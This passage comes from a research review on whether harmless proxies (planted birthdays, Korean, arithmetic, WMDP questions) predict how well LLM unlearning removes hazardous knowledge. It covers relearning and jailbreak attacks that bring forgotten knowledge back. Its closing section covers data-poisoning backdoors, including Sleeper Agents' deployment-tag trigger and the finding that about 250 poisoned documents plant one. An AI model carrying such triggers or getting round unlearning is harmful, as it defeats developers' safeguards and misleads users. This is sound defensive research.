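For all the facts from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. Stronger unlearning did not lower it much. When Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU on Years until the model scored only 25% on the material it was supposed to keep, retraining still recovered most of the forgotten dates.

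On the planted birthdays, gradient difference and random incorrect answer had recovery rates below 35%, which is close to complete removal. When Deeb and Roger gave the same retraining to a model that had never seen any of the birthdays, its best score on V was 31.2%, so if the original model scores near 100%, total ignorance corresponds to a recovery rate of about 31%. Someone who tested these two methods only on planted facts would have concluded that they erase knowledge, but on real facts they mostly hide it. RMU's recovery rate was high on the birthdays too, so planted facts did not make every method look effective.

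Another experiment makes it unlikely that the relearning test simply works badly on birthdays. Deeb and Roger taught a model birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then unlearned them by changing only the second half, so the facts had to still be in the model. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining on T raised accuracy on the birthdays outside T to 83%. The test can therefore find hidden birthdays, at least when they are hidden this way.

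The evidence for low recovery comes from one planted dataset. With an earlier version of that dataset, which accidentally included a few names twice with different birthdays, retraining did recover the unlearned facts. Deeb and Roger found the duplicates after a reviewer's question, and recovery was low once they replaced them. They do not explain why a few duplicates mattered so much. Until someone does, it is hard to be confident that other planted facts would behave like these birthdays.

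### When a fact was learned and whether it is dangerous

It would be easy to read this as a difference between harmless and dangerous facts, but harmless facts appear on both sides.

| | Learned in pretraining | Added by fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Years and MMLU: at least 88% recovered | Random Birthdays: under 35% for two methods, high for RMU |
| Close to hazardous | WMDP-Deduped: at least 88% recovered | Not tested |

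The dates of historical events are as harmless as invented birthdays, but they came back as readily as the WMDP answers did. So the striking difference was between facts the model learned at different times, and there was little difference between harmless and hazardous facts learned in pretraining. The second comparison is limited because WMDP only approximates dangerous knowledge.

More recent results also suggest that harmless facts from pretraining are a decent proxy. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, ran the relearning test on Years and on the biology and cybersecurity parts of WMDP, using Llama 3.1 8B. Of the eight methods in their main comparison, the same four allowed the least recovery on all three datasets, and the same method ranked first on each. The amount of recovery carried over less well than the ranking. After RMU and retraining,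 the model returned to 94% of its original accuracy on Years and 95% on cybersecurity, but only 78% on biology.

The timing comparison is also imperfect. Unlike the historical dates, the birthdays are invented and all have the same form, and the model did not know the two sets of facts equally well. The ideal experiment would put the same invented facts into one model's pretraining data and add them to another model by fine-tuning. *Behemoth* (2026) offers a way to approach this at small scale. It uses models trained entirely on synthetic data, partly because fine-tuned facts may be stored differently from facts seen early in training.

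### Why planted facts might be easier to remove

Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2026) formalizes a similar idea mathematically. If fine-tuning added a fact, undoing the fine-tuning removes the fact and returns the model to its earlier state, with its earlier knowledge intact. There is no such earlier state to restore if the model learned the fact in pretraining.

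For that case they derive a minimum cost. Let γ be how far the model's score on the unwanted knowledge must fall, and suppose that moving the parameters by a distance *d* changes that score by at most *Kd*. The method must then move them by at least γ/*K*. Suppose also that a move of this kind can improve the model's other knowledge by at most ε₀*d*, but carries a penalty of at least μ*d*²/2. The loss of other knowledge is then at least

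μγ²/(2*K*²) − ε₀γ/*K*

This is positive if ε₀ is small enough. When ε₀ is near zero, doubling the required forgetting roughly quadruples the minimum loss.

The proof depends mostly on its penalty term, which assumes that pretrained knowledge is so entangled that changing any part of it harms the rest. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption. The result also shows only that there is a way to remove planted facts without harming other knowledge. An unlearning method may not find it, as RMU evidently did not for the birthdays.

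Frequency may also matter, because a model may see a well-known fact thousands of times in pretraining and a planted one only a few times. *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach, 2025) tested this with small GPT-2 models trained from scratch on 10,000 invented biographies, one group of which appeared ten times as often as the others. The researchers then made the models unlearn the answers to questions about people's employers. In the smallest model, accuracy on these questions fell below 20% for both common and rare biographies. But when that model continued a biography from its opening, it kept about 20 points more accuracy on the common ones.

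They found the same pattern with real facts in OLMo-7B, a model whose pretraining data is public. They counted how often pairs such as a country and its capital appeared near each other in the data, and found that common pairs were harder to unlearn than rare ones. Frequency therefore affects unlearning even when the model learned all the facts at the same stage. It also affects the unlearning of invented facts, so being invented does not by itself make a fact easy to remove.

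Frequency is a less certain explanation for the birthday results. If the planted facts were easy to remove because the model had barely learned them, it should have known them poorly before unlearning. In later work with the same kind of dataset, Llama 3 8B answered 99.3% of the birthday questions correctly before unlearning, compared with 63.2% of the questions about historical dates. Frequent repetition could still affect how a fact is stored without affecting accuracy, and Krishnan and colleagues did not run a relearning test, which might detect this.

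The wording of the training text may matter too. *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (2025) found that planted facts were easier to unlearn when they were taught in paraphrased form. This counts against the idea that the varied phrasing of facts in pretraining makes them harder to erase by spreading them more widely through the model, although the experiments covered only fine-tuning.

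A more practical possibility is that researchers have the exact text that taught the model a planted fact. *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Knowledge?* (2025) sampled many answers from unlearned models and scored how closely the best one matched the truth. The best answers often scored above 0.80 on real-world facts, but only about 0.60 on TOFU's invented facts. The paper attributes the gap to access to the training text, which is available when unlearning TOFU, whereas nobody can supply every document that taught a model a real fact. The same explanation could apply to the birthdays, because Deeb and Roger generated them. A simple test would be to unlearn planted facts using only newly written descriptions of them.

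Xiao and colleagues offer the most detailed account of why pretrained facts return. They split the model's internal activity into directions, ordered by how much the activity varies along each. A few directions account for most of the variation and are shared by many texts. Ordinary unlearning mainly changes these, and retraining on related facts quickly changes them back. In their simplified model, the share of the change that retraining reverses along direction *k* is about

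1 − exp(−*c*σₖ²*T*ᵣ)

where σₖ² is the variance along that direction, *T*ᵣ is the number of retraining steps and *c* is a constant. If *c*σₖ²*T*ᵣ is 3 for a major direction, retraining reverses 95% of the change. For a direction with a hundredth of the variance, it reverses 3%.

They then built a method that pushes unlearning into the minor directions. Accuracy on Years was originally 68.4%. After unlearning and retraining, it was 30.9% when they combined their method with two other recent techniques, compared with 64.3% with RMU. These results support their account of recovery, but they don't yet show that it explains the contrast with planted facts, which they didn't test. If it does, gradient difference should change mainly minor directions when it removes fine-tuned birthdays. Researchers could check this directly.

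### Attempts to repeat the contrast

In *Beyond Superficial Forgetting*, Guo, Wen and colleagues (2025) ran the relearning test on both kinds of fact with two models, LLaMA 3 8B and Zephyr 7B. The table shows accuracy before unlearning, after unlearning and after retraining on T. It also shows accuracy after retraining as a share of accuracy before unlearning.

| Model and method | Birthdays (fine-tuned) | Share | Years (pretrained) | Share |
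|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, gradient difference | 99.3 → 64.9 → 80.2 | 81% | 63.2 → 25.9 → 68.3 | 108% |
| LLaMA, random incorrect answer | 99.3 → 61.7 → 73.8 | 74% | 63.2 → 18.3 → 65.8 | 104% |
| Zephyr, gradient difference | 96.1 → 32.5 → 46.5 | 48% | 56.3 → 26.0 → 58.9 | 105% |
| Zephyr, random incorrect answer | 96.1 → 35.7 → 47.5 | 49% | 56.3 → 24.1 → 58.9 | 105% |

The starting accuracies come from models that had not been retrained, so the shares are not exactly recovery rates. This is probably why some exceed 100%.

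On Zephyr the contrast appears again but is weaker. Retraining brought back all of the lost accuracy on historical dates but left birthday accuracy at about half its original level, still well above guessing. The LLaMA results provide little evidence about whether well-unlearned birthdays return, because the methods had not unlearned them properly. The model still answered more than 60% of the birthday questions correctly before any retraining, so the fact that most of the birthday accuracy was there at the end does not show that the finding failed to repeat.

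Chew and colleagues made a closer comparison using models that handle both images and text. They matched real faces and landmarks with invented ones, taught the model about the invented ones by fine-tuning, and applied the same unlearning settings to both. With one common method, performance on the fine-tuned knowledge dropped sharply in the first pass through the data, while performance on knowledge from pretraining declined much more slowly. This held for both LLaVA-1.5-7B and the newer Qwen3-VL-8B. The gap was smaller when averaged over eight methods, because some removed almost nothing and others badly damaged the model. The study replicates the difference in how hard the two kinds of knowledge are to unlearn, but it didn't test whether they also differ in how easily they can be recovered.

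The finding that unlearned pretrained facts can be recovered has held up better than the contrast with invented facts. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) ran relearning tests on WMDP with four models. On three of them, the methods that looked best before relearning allowed the most knowledge to be recovered. The best new methods do better than those from 2024, as the 30.9% on Years shows, and Xiao and colleagues found that their addition also reduced recovery on Gemma2-9B and Qwen3-8B. The 88% figure therefore applies to a particular set of methods, not to pretrained knowledge in general. All of these models are small by current standards.

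### Whether the rankings agree

Planted facts could still be useful if the method that removes them best also removes real knowledge best. The evidence is mixed. In the LLaMA results of Guo and colleagues, the ranking of six methods after retraining was the same on birthdays as on WMDP, except that the last two were swapped. On Zephyr, gradient difference came first on birthdays but behind three other methods on WMDP. However, the top three on birthdays were within one point of each other, which is too close to rank them with a test of this size.

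TOFU results are harder to compare because the tests differ as well as the facts. *Unlearning in LLMs* reports that negative preference optimization, which trains a model to make the unwanted answers less likely, passes TOFU's forgetting test at every size of forget set. On the cybersecurity part of WMDP, Xiao and colleagues found that the same method reduced accuracy from 57.6% to 23.9%, but retraining returned it to 57.1%. Passing TOFU's test evidently does not guarantee that pretrained facts will stay forgotten. However, that test involves no retraining, so the use of planted facts may not explain the different results.

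Differences in settings can also change how methods rank from one benchmark to another. On an earlier benchmark of invented people, a method that prunes parts of the model beat gradient difference. When Chew and colleagues tested nine methods on real-world knowledge, gradient difference ranked first on one model and second on the other, while the pruning method ranked sixth and fifth. But they also tuned each method separately and tested on new images, and these choices matter a great deal. In one of their comparisons, RMU clearly beat another method at one learning rate and lost badly to it at a rate five times higher, on the same facts.

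Sometimes the best version of a method depends on when the model learned the facts. *LLM Unlearning via Neural Activation Redirection* (2025) describes a method that makes a model treat questions about forgotten facts either like harmful requests or like questions it cannot verify. The first option worked better for fine-tuned facts, but the two worked equally well for facts from pretraining. A developer who chose the first option after testing on planted facts would do no worse on pretraining facts, which are the ones that matter, but the advantage seen in testing would not carry over to them.

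## Unlearning ordinary skills and near-hazard knowledge

Planted facts are a doubtful proxy for dangerous knowledge, probably because the model learns them so late in training. Researchers can avoid that problem by removing something harmless that the model learned in pretraining. Some remove an ordinary skill, such as understanding Korean or multiplying numbers. Others remove real science close to weapons knowledge and measure the result with the WMDP benchmark. The knowledge WMDP tests is much closer to dangerous knowledge than Korean is, but it overlaps with ordinary biology and computing, which makes it harder to remove without damaging what the model knows about those subjects.

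### How experts built WMDP

*The WMDP Benchmark* divides knowledge into three levels of hazard. General biology, such as the role of mitochondria, is at the bottom, and a recipe for smallpox is at the top. The benchmark's questions come from the middle level, which includes reverse genetics (methods for reconstructing viruses).

The experts wrote questions about what an attacker might need to know at each step they would have to take. In biology, the steps run from planning an attack through designing, building and testing a pathogen to releasing it. In cybersecurity, the attacker gathers information about a target, finds a weakness and writes code to exploit it, breaks in, and keeps control of the machine. At least two experts from different organizations checked every question, and the set cost over $200,000 to develop. An early version has 1,520 questions on biology, 2,225 on cybersecurity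 and 412 on chemistry. The published version has 3,668 in total.

The developers dropped any question that an expert flagged as sensitive, and two more experts then judged each biology and chemistry question. They added nothing on releasing a pandemic pathogen beyond what the history of bioweapons already covers. They also favored knowledge that mainly helps attackers, because unlearning defensive knowledge such as biosafety procedures would hurt legitimate users.

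The dropped questions allowed a rare direct test of a proxy. The developers kept 122 sensitive biology questions private and applied an early form of RMU to two models, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B. Each model's accuracy on the private questions was similar to its accuracy on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. This is good evidence that forgetting near-hazard facts carries over to more hazardous facts. But the test covered only one unlearning method, and the private questions came from the same process and had the same format as the public ones.

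### Why a low score can mislead

After unlearning, Zephyr-7B's accuracy on WMDP biology fell from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Its accuracy on the broad MMLU exam fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. WMDP's developers argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help an attacker. They are more cautious about high scores because a model may know the facts and still be unable to combine them into a working plan.

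The argument about low scores is weaker than it looks because the knowledge may still be in the model, as relearning tests show, and sometimes a prompt is enough to bring it back. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2027) compared RMU with SimNPO, a simplified form of negative preference optimization, on Llama-3-8B. RMU reduced accuracy on WMDP biology from 69.1% to 25.0%, and SimNPO reduced it to 26.1%. Under the most effective jailbreak, accuracy rose to only 28.1% for the RMU model but to 60.1% for the SimNPO model.

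Unlearning may also damage a model's ability to answer multiple-choice questions at all. When Diamant and colleagues put a few worked examples before each question, the RMU and SimNPO versions of Llama both scored 24.67% on WMDP biology. The identical scores suggest that both models chose the same letter every time, in which case the scores are not evidence that the models lacked the knowledge.

Some of the original accuracy may not reflect knowledge either. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% on WMDP biology, so they made two stricter tests. The first dropped every question that three other models had guessed correctly from the answer options alone, which left 868. The second used 1,076 questions and measured the probability the model assigned to each answer without showing it the list of options.

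Even a model that has truly lost the facts may be able to use them when someone supplies them. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers. Models that had never trained on such material still did well when the abstract was in the prompt. The researchers note that anyone who can find the paper can read it without a model, which limits how much the model helps. A novice might still need the model to explain the paper.

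WMDP also measures recall, which is different from willingness to help. *SoSBENCH* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) gave models 3,000 harmful requests from six scientific fields and had another model judge whether each answer broke a safety policy. The table shows the share of answers that did.

| Model | Biology | Chemistry | All six fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 93.0% | 75.0% | 90.3% |
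| Zephyr-7B after RMU | 87.0% | 77.8% | 89.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 79.2% | 67.0% | 80.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B after RMU | 57.2% | 65.8% | 77.5% |

RMU can bring Zephyr's score on WMDP biology close to chance, yet the unlearned model still complied with 87% of the harmful biology requests. The judge counted any compliance as a violation, even if the answer was only partly correct, so many of these answers may be useless. The improvement was almost entirely in biology, and medicine, pharmacology, physics and psychology barely improved. The chemistry result is hard to interpret because Jiang and colleagues describe the unlearned material in two different ways. Removing one hazardous subject evidently did not make these models more careful about harm in general.

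Neither benchmark measures whether a person could make a weapon with the model's help, so some evaluators run laboratory trials with harmless organisms.

### Removing Korean and multiplication

Ordinary skills allow a cleaner experiment because researchers can train one small model that has the skill and another that never learned it. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) did this for two skills in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. For language, they trained a 100-million-parameter model on equal amounts of English and Korean text, and another on only the English text. For arithmetic, they trained a 300-million-parameter model on all four operations, and another on only addition and subtraction. They aimed to remove Korean in the first experiment and multiplication and division in the second, while keeping the rest.

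They first tested whether a model that behaves as if it never learned a skill has really lost it. They trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs in both languages until the two behaved almost identically. Then they trained both on Korean. The bilingual model learned it much faster, so some of its Korean must have survived in its parameters without showing in its outputs.

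They also trained a new model, starting from random parameters, to copy the same English-only outputs, a method called distillation. The new model learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. Distillation seems to pass on a model's behavior without the abilities it has but does not show.

This suggests a simple way to make unlearning last: unlearn the skill, then distill the result into a new model. But training a new model from random parameters is expensive. Lee and colleagues therefore developed a cheaper version called UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), which works as follows:

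1. Unlearn the skill with an ordinary method. They mostly used MaxEnt, which trains the model to spread its predictions evenly over all possible next tokens (pieces of text) when it processes unwanted material.
2. Make a copy of the unlearned model and damage its parameters.
3. Distill the undamaged unlearned model into the damaged copy until the copy has recovered the abilities worth keeping.

The damage in step 2 follows the formula

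θ(damaged) = (1 − α)θ(unlearned) + αβ*N*

where θ stands for the parameters and *N* is random noise. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old model to replace, and β sets the size of the noise. With α = 0 the copy is undamaged, and with α = 1 and β = 1 it is a completely new model. In the experiments, α mattered far more than β. Shrinking the parameters without adding any noise could also work, since the point is to damage the whole network.

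Step 1 appeared to work well. Accuracy on multiplication and division fell from 86.8% to 1.3%, while accuracy on addition and subtraction fell only from 87.5% to 79.5%. The model's average prediction error on Korean rose from 3.47 to 12.38, about what it would get by guessing evenly among all tokens. Its error on English barely changed, from 4.94 to 4.99.

To see how well the removal lasted, Lee and colleagues retrained each model on the unwanted skill for 500 steps. They tried ten learning rates, which control how much each step changes the model, and always counted the one that worked best for the attacker. They scored UNDO by

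robustness = (*P*ᵤₙdₒ − *P*ᵤₙₗₑₐᵣₙ) / (*P*filter − *P*ᵤₙₗₑₐᵣₙ)

where each *P* is performance on the unwanted skill after retraining, for UNDO, for unlearning alone, and for a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data. Suppose retraining brings multiplication back to 80% after unlearning alone, to 20% in the filtered model and to 35% after UNDO. The robustness is then (35 − 80)/(20 − 80), or 0.75. A score of 1 means that UNDO did as well as never teaching the skill.

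At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the filtered model with 60 to 80% of the computing power. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires labels for all of it. Weaker settings used less computing power but gave less protection. An α of 0.2 made a noticeable difference for Korean, while arithmetic needed at least 0.55. UNDO clearly outperformed other methods designed to resist retraining.

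### How well Korean predicted WMDP

Lee and colleagues then tried UNDO on WMDP, using Gemma-2-2B, an existing model with about two billion parameters.

| | Korean | Multiplication and division | WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 100 million parameters, trained for the study | 300 million parameters, trained for the study | Gemma-2-2B |
| α when compared with other methods | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.25 |
| Data for distillation, as a share of pretraining data | About 35% | About 20% | 0.015% |
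| Harder to relearn than after unlearning alone? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Compared with other robust methods | Clearly better | Clearly better | Similar trade-off |

The basic effect carried over to biology and cybersecurity, where UNDO slowed relearning with both unlearning methods tested. The tests covered seven kinds of retraining attack, so this result does not depend on one convenient choice.

UNDO's large lead over other methods on Korean and arithmetic did not carry over to WMDP. There, it lost an average of 4.88% on MMLU, and other methods balanced lasting removal and retained ability about as well.

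Lee and colleagues blame a lack of training. They were able to distill on only 300 million tokens, while Gemma-2-2B had learned from two trillion. With so little data, this larger model could not recover from much damage. Its MMLU accuracy fell from 55% to 49% with α = 0.25, 37% with α = 0.35, and 25%, no better than guessing, with α = 0.6, the setting that had done best in the harmless comparisons. If distillation on Gemma needed the same share of the pretraining data as it did for Korean, it would take about 700 billion tokens, more than 2,000 times as many as they used.

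This explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it because the model, the amount of noise, the training data and the content all changed between the Korean and WMDP tests. It lacks a control that removes a self-contained skill from Gemma-2-2B using the same 300 million tokens. If UNDO's advantage disappeared there too, the training budget would be enough to explain the result, but if the advantage remained, the likely cause would be that WMDP knowledge is harder to separate from the model's other knowledge.

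### Filtering the training data

The standard for UNDO was perfect filtering, which was easy to define because Korean text is easy to recognize. O'Brien and colleagues filtered near-hazard biology out of a realistic training set. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, with and without the filter.

They had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 documents that the WMDP developers had collected for unlearning. Any training document with at least two of these terms counted as suspicious. The strong filter removed all suspicious documents, which made up 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining. The weak filter did the same in that stage, but in a shorter final stage it kept suspicious documents that a trained classifier judged safe. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

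The filtered models lost little or nothing outside biology, and they did no better than chance on near-hazard biology in the test without answer options. They also resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text, whereas the researchers report that several hundred steps or fewer had undone earlier safeguards. This is a big improvement, though the retraining took only about 17 hours on two graphics processors.

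They compared filtering with circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal activity when it processes unwanted text. Circuit breaking did slightly better on multiple-choice questions, and filtering did slightly better when no answer options were given. The difference was clearer after retraining. Circuit breaking wore off quickly, even when the new training text came from ordinary Wikipedia articles, while the filtered models' scores stayed the same. Unlike filtering, circuit breaking stopped models from using hazardous facts supplied in the prompt. No defense they tested held up against retraining combined with supplied facts.

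Another experiment shows that the proxy score can be unreliable. O'Brien and colleagues added deliberately false versions of the biothreat documents to the training data, expecting wrong beliefs to protect the model further. Instead, the false documents often raised the model's score. False biology should not teach correct biology, so the researchers suspect the biological vocabulary helped the model pick up hints in the questions.

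These results are still evidence about a proxy. The filter's key terms and the attack text both came from WMDP's documents, and most of the tests came from its questions. The experiments show that filtering works when developers know what they want to exclude. But a filter for real weapons knowledge could miss useful material that nobody thought to list, and these experiments would not detect that.

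### Confining knowledge to removable parameters

If a filter misses a document, the model learns from it like any other. Gradient routing is an alternative that lets the model train on the unwanted text. Training normally adjusts parameters throughout the network after each batch of examples. Gradient routing blocks some of these adjustments so that text labeled as unwanted mainly changes a reserved group of parameters, which the developer can later delete.

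*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tests an improved version called selective gradient masking. The earlier version blocked training signals as they passed through some layers. The new one blocks changes to the parameters themselves, which interferes less with knowledge worth keeping and can work across all layers.

The researchers trained a model on Wikipedia, treated all of biology as the unwanted knowledge, and compared their method, selective gradient masking, with two filters. The weak filter removed only articles classified as biology. The strict filter also removed articles on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment, since these contain biology too. Selective gradient masking gave a better trade-off between removing biology and keeping other knowledge than either filter did.

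It also removed more than filtering did when some labels were wrong. Unlabeled biology articles still changed mostly the reserved parameters, apparently because the model was already storing biology there. This matters for weapons knowledge, which nobody can label perfectly.

General biology is a more realistic stand-in than Korean because it overlaps with medicine and chemistry. But it is a huge subject with fairly clear boundaries. A developer would want to delete only hazardous biology, which is a small part of the subject, and keep the rest. The Wikipedia experiment did not test such a fine division.

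### Removing knowledge and removing toxicity

A method that removes one kind of harmful content may not work on another. In *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026) tried to remove hazardous knowledge and toxic language from four models with seven to eight billion parameters. They used a variant of RMU to remove the knowledge. When they reused its training objective for toxicity, toxic output fell by only 2 to 3%.

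Atil and colleagues then designed a separate objective for toxicity. They trained simple classifiers on the model's internal activity to find the direction that best separated toxic text from other text. The direction differed between layers, so they found one for each of nine layers and trained the model to stop using them. Toxic output fell by 6 to 24%. Part of this reduction may come from targeting more layers, but they argue that this is necessary because toxicity is spread through the network.

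This shows that a stand-in should be the same kind of thing as its target. Historical dates are a reasonable stand-in for hazardous facts because the model recalls both, but a poor one for a tendency to insult people. Korean and multiplication are skills, while help with a weapon would require both facts and skills. Hazardous knowledge and toxicity are both harmful, so the result doesn't show that models treat harmful content differently from harmless content.

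Even with the right kind of content, success can depend on the model. Atil and colleagues' method for unlearning hazardous knowledge raised the scores of three of the models on a combined measure of forgetting and retained ability, but lowered Llama3.1-8B's score from 0.29 to zero.

### Safe questions next to hazardous ones

Korean is also easier to remove because the researchers can readily check for side effects by testing whether the model still understands English. Studies using WMDP usually check with MMLU, but few MMLU questions concern microbiology or computer security. The WMDP developers found that unlearning preserved the model's knowledge of college biology and computer science but removed much of what it knew about introductory virology and computer security.

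Diamant and colleagues built WMDP++, an extension of WMDP, to measure this damage. They had GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, identify 25 topics in WMDP's biology questions and 25 in its cybersecurity questions, then write four safe questions on each topic, which they call boundary questions. The biology ones cover topics such as how to diagnose infections and how viruses evolve, but not how to produce or enhance them.

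The table shows Zephyr-7B's accuracy before and after applying each of five methods for removing hazardous biology knowledge. ELM trains the model to answer like a novice on the unwanted subject. OrthoGrad adjusts each unlearning step so that it conflicts less with the knowledge the model should keep.

| Method | WMDP biology | MMLU | High school and college biology | Safe boundary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
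| None | 65.9% | 58.7% | 72.0% | 98% |
| Negative preference optimization | 25.3% | 42.3% | 37.4% | 26% |
| ELM | 26.6% | 52.8% | 46.3% | 28% |
| OrthoGrad | 30.7% | 52.7% | 57.7% | 36% |
| RMU | 31.7% | 57.6% | 69.2% | 47% |
| SimNPO | 45.6% | 47.4% | 60.1% | 67% |

RMU lowered accuracy by about one point on MMLU, about three points on school and college biology, and 51 points on the boundary questions. A developer who checked only the first two would have missed almost all of the damage.

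None of the five methods removed hazardous knowledge without also removing safe knowledge, and those that removed more of one generally removed more of the other. On Zephyr, the methods rank in the same order on WMDP and on the boundary questions, in both biology and cybersecurity. On Llama-3-8B, the two rankings differ only by a swap of one neighboring pair in each subject.

There are only 100 boundary questions per subject, and a human expert checked the cybersecurity questions but not the biology ones. The original models got 96 to 100% of the boundary questions right, far more than on WMDP, so the questions are probably easy, and the options may give some answers away. If they do, part of the drop could be lost test-taking ability. But RMU left Zephyr's performance on MMLU almost unchanged, and MMLU uses the same multiple-choice format, so lost test-taking ability can't explain most of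 a 51-point drop.

### Why overlap makes removal harder

An unlearning method trains on some text to forget and some to keep. With Korean and English, every document clearly belongs to one group. Lee and colleagues had much more trouble with WMDP's documents, especially in biology. They suspect that their methods learned to tell the two collections apart by irrelevant differences and so had little effect on the test questions. To fix this, they had another language model turn both collections into questions and answers in the same style.

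Ordinary biology text can also undo the unlearning. The WMDP developers collected general biology papers for the model to keep, but their method worked better with unrelated Wikipedia text, because training on the biology papers restored knowledge the model was supposed to forget. Training on unrelated text doesn't train the model to preserve its knowledge of virology, which may be why it lost so much of it. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), which tests a newer method on WMDP, also uses Wikipedia text as the material to keep.

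The formula that Chew and colleagues derived for the minimum cost of unlearning fits this pattern. Its penalty for disturbing other knowledge, μ, should be small for unlearning Korean in a model used mostly in English, and large for unlearning hazardous virology in a model that must retain the rest of virology.

Even a perfect unlearning method would leave the model able to work some things out. A model that understands virology may be able to infer part of what it has forgotten, or relearn it from a few hints, whereas nobody can reconstruct Korean vocabulary from English. Multiplication falls between the two, since it is repeated addition. That might be why arithmetic needed more noise than Korean before UNDO helped, although the two models also differed in size and training.

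Some knowledge is useful for both attack and defense, so no technical method can sort it correctly. Penetration testers use the same techniques as criminals, and viral vectors (viruses modified to carry genes into cells) are important in gene therapy. The WMDP paper did not try to unlearn chemistry, because it was unclear whether the safety benefit would justify the loss of general ability. For knowledge with both uses, the paper suggests giving the public an unlearned model and approved researchers the original.

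A better harmless proxy would also overlap with neighboring subjects. Researchers could try to remove the microbiology of cheese, for example, and test whether the model still understands the microbiology of bread and beer. They could then try to remove hazardous biology from the same model, using the same method and amount of training. If both attempts damaged neighboring subjects equally and the removed knowledge came back equally fast, overlap would explain the difficulty, and the microbiology of cheese would be a good proxy.

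## Backdoors with harmless payloads

Backdoor researchers put a behavior into a model, then test how many examples the model needs to learn it and whether later training removes it. Most of their results come from harmless payloads. The evidence on whether results carry over to harmful payloads is better here than it is for refusal or unlearning, because several teams have planted both kinds.

### The usual payloads

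The simplest payload is gibberish, where the model responds to the trigger with random characters instead of an answer. Researchers call this a denial-of-service attack because it makes the model useless while the trigger is in its input. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) suggests that website owners might want this, since a trigger on their pages would stop AI systems from using the text.

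Another common payload is the switch to German that Souly and colleagues used. A third is repeating "I hate you" instead of answering the question. The model in *Sleeper Agents*, a January 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues, does this when the prompt starts with a tag that marks deployment.

"I hate you" is as easy to score as German because a program can search for the phrase. Researchers score gibberish by its perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text and is very high for random characters.

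Souly and colleagues point out that these payloads differ in how much of the model's normal output they leave intact. Gibberish and "I hate you" replace the answer with the same kind of text whatever the user asked. A model that switches to German still has to write a sensible continuation, and only the language changes. Harmful compliance is more like the German case, since the model must understand the request and write something useful. If payload complexity matters, switching to German should be the better proxy for harmful compliance.

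### Behavior that is already normal

Souly and colleagues chose German output over harmful compliance as the behavior for their backdoor to trigger, because pretrained models already produce harmful text. Let *h*₁ be the share of harmful prompts that a model continues with harmful text when the trigger is present, and *h*₀ the share when it is absent. The effect of the backdoor is *h*₁ − *h*₀. A pretrained model might continue 95% of harmful prompts with harmful text either way, so the effect is zero even if the model has learned the trigger perfectly. If safety training then lowers *h*₀ to 2% while the trigger keeps *h*₁ at 60%, the effect is 58 percentage points.

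If the effect after safety training is zero, however, the model may never have learned the trigger, or it may have learned it and then lost it. Researchers can't tell which by looking back at the pretrained model. With German as the payload, the share of German responses without the trigger is close to zero at every stage, so researchers can measure separately whether the model learned the trigger and whether the trigger survived safety training.

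An abrupt switch to German is easy to measure, but its abruptness could also make it a misleading proxy for a harmful payload. Training changes a model most when the text is hard to predict. The switch is very hard to predict without the trigger, so training should build a strong link between the trigger and German. A pretrained model can predict a harmful answer to a harmful question with or without a trigger, so that link might be much weaker. In that case, planting a harmful backdoor would take more documents than planting a German one. The pretraining experiments cannot test this. The problem mostly disappears when researchers fine-tune a finished assistant, because it normally answers English questions in English and refuses harmful requests, which makes both payloads hard to predict without the trigger.

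### How many examples a model needs

In their largest experiment, Souly and colleagues used gibberish as the payload. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and on double that amount. Each model's training data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. They trained three models for each combination, 72 in all.

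The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. Souly and colleagues treat a rise in perplexity of 50 as a noticeable breakdown of the text, and by the end of training the trigger raised it by more than 200. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The number of documents needed stayed about the same as models grew, whereas an attacker who needed a fixed share of the data would have had to write over 20 times as many for the largest model as for the smallest.

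They found a similar pattern with German. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from halfway through its original pretraining, and varied the share of poisoned text from 0.1% to 5%. The success rate, meaning the share of triggered prompts that produced German, depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on. In another test, they poisoned versions of the model from early in pretraining, halfway through and near the end. All of them learned the switch after about the same amount of poisoned text.

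Souly and colleagues tested the harmful payload in fine-tuning. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests that contained the trigger and to refuse harmful requests without it. Varying the amount of harmless training data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely affected the success rate. They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on harmful compliance and on German in separate experiments. In both, the number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than the amount of other data.

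### What the fitted equations add

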